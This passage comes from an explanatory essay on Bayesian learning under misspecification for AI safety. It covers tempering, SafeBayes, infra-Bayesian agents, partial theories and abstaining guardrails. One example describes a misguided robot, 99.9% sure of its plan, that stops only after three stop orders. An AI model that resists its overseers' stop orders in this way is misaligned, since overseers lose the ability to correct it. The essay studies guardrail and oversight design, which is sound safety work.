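The learner would predict 50% if it gave the hypotheses weights of 60% and 40%. To keep its prediction there, it would need a power of about 3 divided by the number of tosses, so that 1,000 tosses counted for no more than three. Only someone who already knew the coin was fair could choose that power.

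The same thing happens for very broad classes of hypotheses and data. Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, shows that when the ordinary and tempered posteriors converge, they converge on the same hypotheses. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a related result that, if the power stays within fixed limits, the tempered learner's predictions approach those of the single best-fitting hypothesis as data accumulate.

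Grünwald proposed a way to choose the power from the data, called SafeBayes, which Grünwald and van Ommen tested on their regression problem. It works as follows:

1. List some candidate powers, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.
2. For each power, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Draw a hypothesis at random from that posterior and work out its expected log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to what happens next.
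4. Add up these losses and choose the power with the smallest total.

The random draw in step 3 is essential because scoring hypotheses one at a time exposes bad ones that scoring their average would hide. In the regression problem, an average over many bad hypotheses had a high likelihood. In one version of that problem with 100 data points, SafeBayes selected a power of about 0.4 and predicted far better than ordinary updating.

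SafeBayes wouldn't help with the two-hypothesis coin. The 30% hypothesis has an average log-loss of 0.78 per toss and the 80% hypothesis 0.92, so the total loss tends to be smallest when the posterior moves to the 30% hypothesis as fast as possible. SafeBayes would therefore usually choose a power of 1. Grünwald and van Ommen designed it for posteriors that stay spread over many hypotheses, and it chooses a small power only in such cases.

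Another proposal is to choose the power with a posterior predictive check. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard linear model with bell-curve noise, the proposed check can't distinguish one power from another.

Tempering is better at correcting credible intervals. In the earlier example, the learner assumed a measurement variance of 1 when the true variance was 9, and a power of 1/9 gives its interval exactly the right width. But *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* points out that one power generally can't correct the intervals for every parameter. If measurements of a second quantity in the same model had half the assumed standard deviation, that quantity's interval would need a power of 4.

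In an assistance game, tempering widens the interval but leaves it centered on the wrong value. The assistant that assumed a β of 5 estimated the gap between A and B at 0.17, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.20. Tempering with a power of 0.1 widens the interval to 0.08 to 0.26, which still excludes the true gap of 0.85.

Tempering also does not make a misguided robot easier to stop. One robot in an earlier example was 99.9% sure of a plan and stopped only after three stop orders. If it started with even odds, tempering with a power of 0.5 reduces its odds from 999 to 1 to about 32 to 1. But tempering also weakens each order, which now divides the odds by 4.4 instead of 19, so stopping the robot still takes three orders.

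Scientist AI could benefit more from tempering. When two leaks went unrecorded in the factory's log, ordinary updating cut the probability of the correct theory of harm to about 1 in 9,800. Tempering with a power of 0.5 leaves it at 1 in 100, high enough for the theory to stay in a cautious set with an α of 0.001. But many bad theories also stay in the set. Tempering changes nothing for the untested additive, because both theories fit the records equally well.

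A more flexible version replaces the log-likelihood with a measure of error that suits the decision. In the pump example, 200 days of data favoured hypothesis A by about 4,000 to 1, although A badly understated the risk of a burst. If the owner scores the hypotheses only on how well they predict bursts, the same data favour hypothesis B by about 3,700 to 1, and the owner buys the insurance. This works because the owner knows which event matters and one hypothesis is right about it.

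### Sets of probabilities and infra-Bayesianism

A hypothesis can also be deliberately vague. An example is the hypothesis that a coin's chance of heads is between 40% and 60% and may change from toss to toss, rather than being fixed at 30%. This is true of a fair coin, although it doesn't describe the coin exactly.

Infra-Bayesianism builds a theory of learning and choice on hypotheses of this kind. Each hypothesis is a set $\Psi$ of probability distributions, and the agent values an outcome $f$ by its worst expectation over the set:

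$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$$

Under the vague hypothesis, a bet that pays $1 on heads is worth at least 40 cents, so the agent would buy it for 35 cents. A learner convinced that the coin lands heads 30% of the time would refuse that price. However, the agent would turn the bet down at 45 cents, even though the bet is really worth 50.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses such sets to weaken realizability. It requires only that the class contain a true constraint on the world, and several constraints can be true at once. One example is a household robot that can predict objects precisely but can describe people only by a range of possible behaviour, which may depend on what the robot did before. The paper proves bounds on how far an agent's total reward can fall below what a true constraint guarantees, so a loose constraint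 gives a weak guarantee. The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

For an assistant, a useful constraint might be that the person picks the better of two options more than half the time. If the person chose A over B 70% of the time, the assistant could then infer that A is better, but not by how much. The constraint holds for someone who is sometimes hurried, but not for someone so short-sighted that they usually pick the worse option. For the cooling system, a constraint might allow the risk of a leak from an untested additive to be anywhere from 1% to 50%. The guardrail would block the additive without using any information about its chemistry, but it would also block a harmless untested dye.

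Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a working infra-Bayesian agent for small problems (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). In one test, it chose between two arms that gave a reward 30% and 70% of the time. In a "risky" world, the 70% arm occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. The agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and instead planned for the worse case.

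When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were had a catastrophe rate of 65%. The infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the right prior both had a rate of 4%. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding the better arm, and its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

This experiment is about a poor prior, because both agents had the risky world in their hypothesis class. An infra-Bayesian agent whose hypotheses did not include a trapped arm would have had no reason to avoid it. The infra-Bayesian approach can help with misspecification because it lets people write down a hypothesis that is vague but true, but someone still has to make that hypothesis broad enough to cover the danger.

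### Partial theories

One open problem in Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper is to find safety bounds that need only partial theories instead of a complete and correct one. A full theory of the world would be too large to compute with. Instead of using one, people come up with cautious accounts of what might go wrong.

A partial theory can be enough to block an action. Suppose the system gives a 20% probability to the claim that the additive attacks rubber, and estimates that if it does, the chance of a leak is at least 30%. The total risk is then at least

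$$0.2\times0.3=0.06$$

This is above the guardrail's 5% limit, so the guardrail can block the additive whatever the rest of the world is like.

Approving an action is harder because an upper limit on the total risk has to allow for every cause. An explanation involving rubber doesn't cover leaks caused by pressure or corrosion. The system could set aside some probability for causes it hasn't thought of, but it would have to estimate that amount without knowing the missing theory.

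Partial theories are also hard to compare by Bayes' rule, which requires the probability each theory assigns to all the data. A theory that makes few predictions has few chances to be wrong. Appel and Kosoy's constraints are one way to make partial theories precise, and their method for learning which constraints hold works like a prediction market. But their bounds apply to total reward over many rounds, so an agent can satisfy them while occasionally causing a disaster.

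Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design has a component that proposes a few statements relevant to each question. The network then estimates how likely those statements are by approximating the full posterior. The proposed statements could include a danger that the system would otherwise miss, but the 2026 safety theorem still measures risk by the full posterior.

### When abstaining is safe

A system could decline to act when its estimate is unreliable. In the 2026 design, the system returns a "no prediction" symbol if an answer would raise the odds of harm too much, and this symbol can trigger a safe fallback.

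This helps only if the system registers its uncertainty. In the cooling example, both theories predict a risk well below the limit, so the guardrail would not abstain unless a misspecification detector flagged the question. Similarly, an assistant has no reason to stop and ask if its model of a person is wrong but fits their behaviour perfectly.

Doing nothing also has to be safe. In the exploding-bandit experiment, the episode ended if the guardrail rejected every arm, but a car in fast traffic can't just stop. An assistant that waits for instructions needs someone who can give them in time.

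Suppose a drug has a 5% chance of seriously harming a patient, who has a 20% chance of serious harm without treatment. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would withhold the drug. The 2026 test would allow it, because treatment lowers the odds of harm from 0.25 to about 0.05. But if the system's theories wrongly imply that the risk without treatment is 1%, the drug appears to multiply the odds by about five, and a guardrail that lets the odds no more than double would withhold it. The test needs good estimates of what happens both if the system acts and if it does nothing.

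The factory has such an estimate because all its records come from cooling systems without the additive. A hospital may have far less evidence about untreated patients, since doctors almost always treat serious illnesses.
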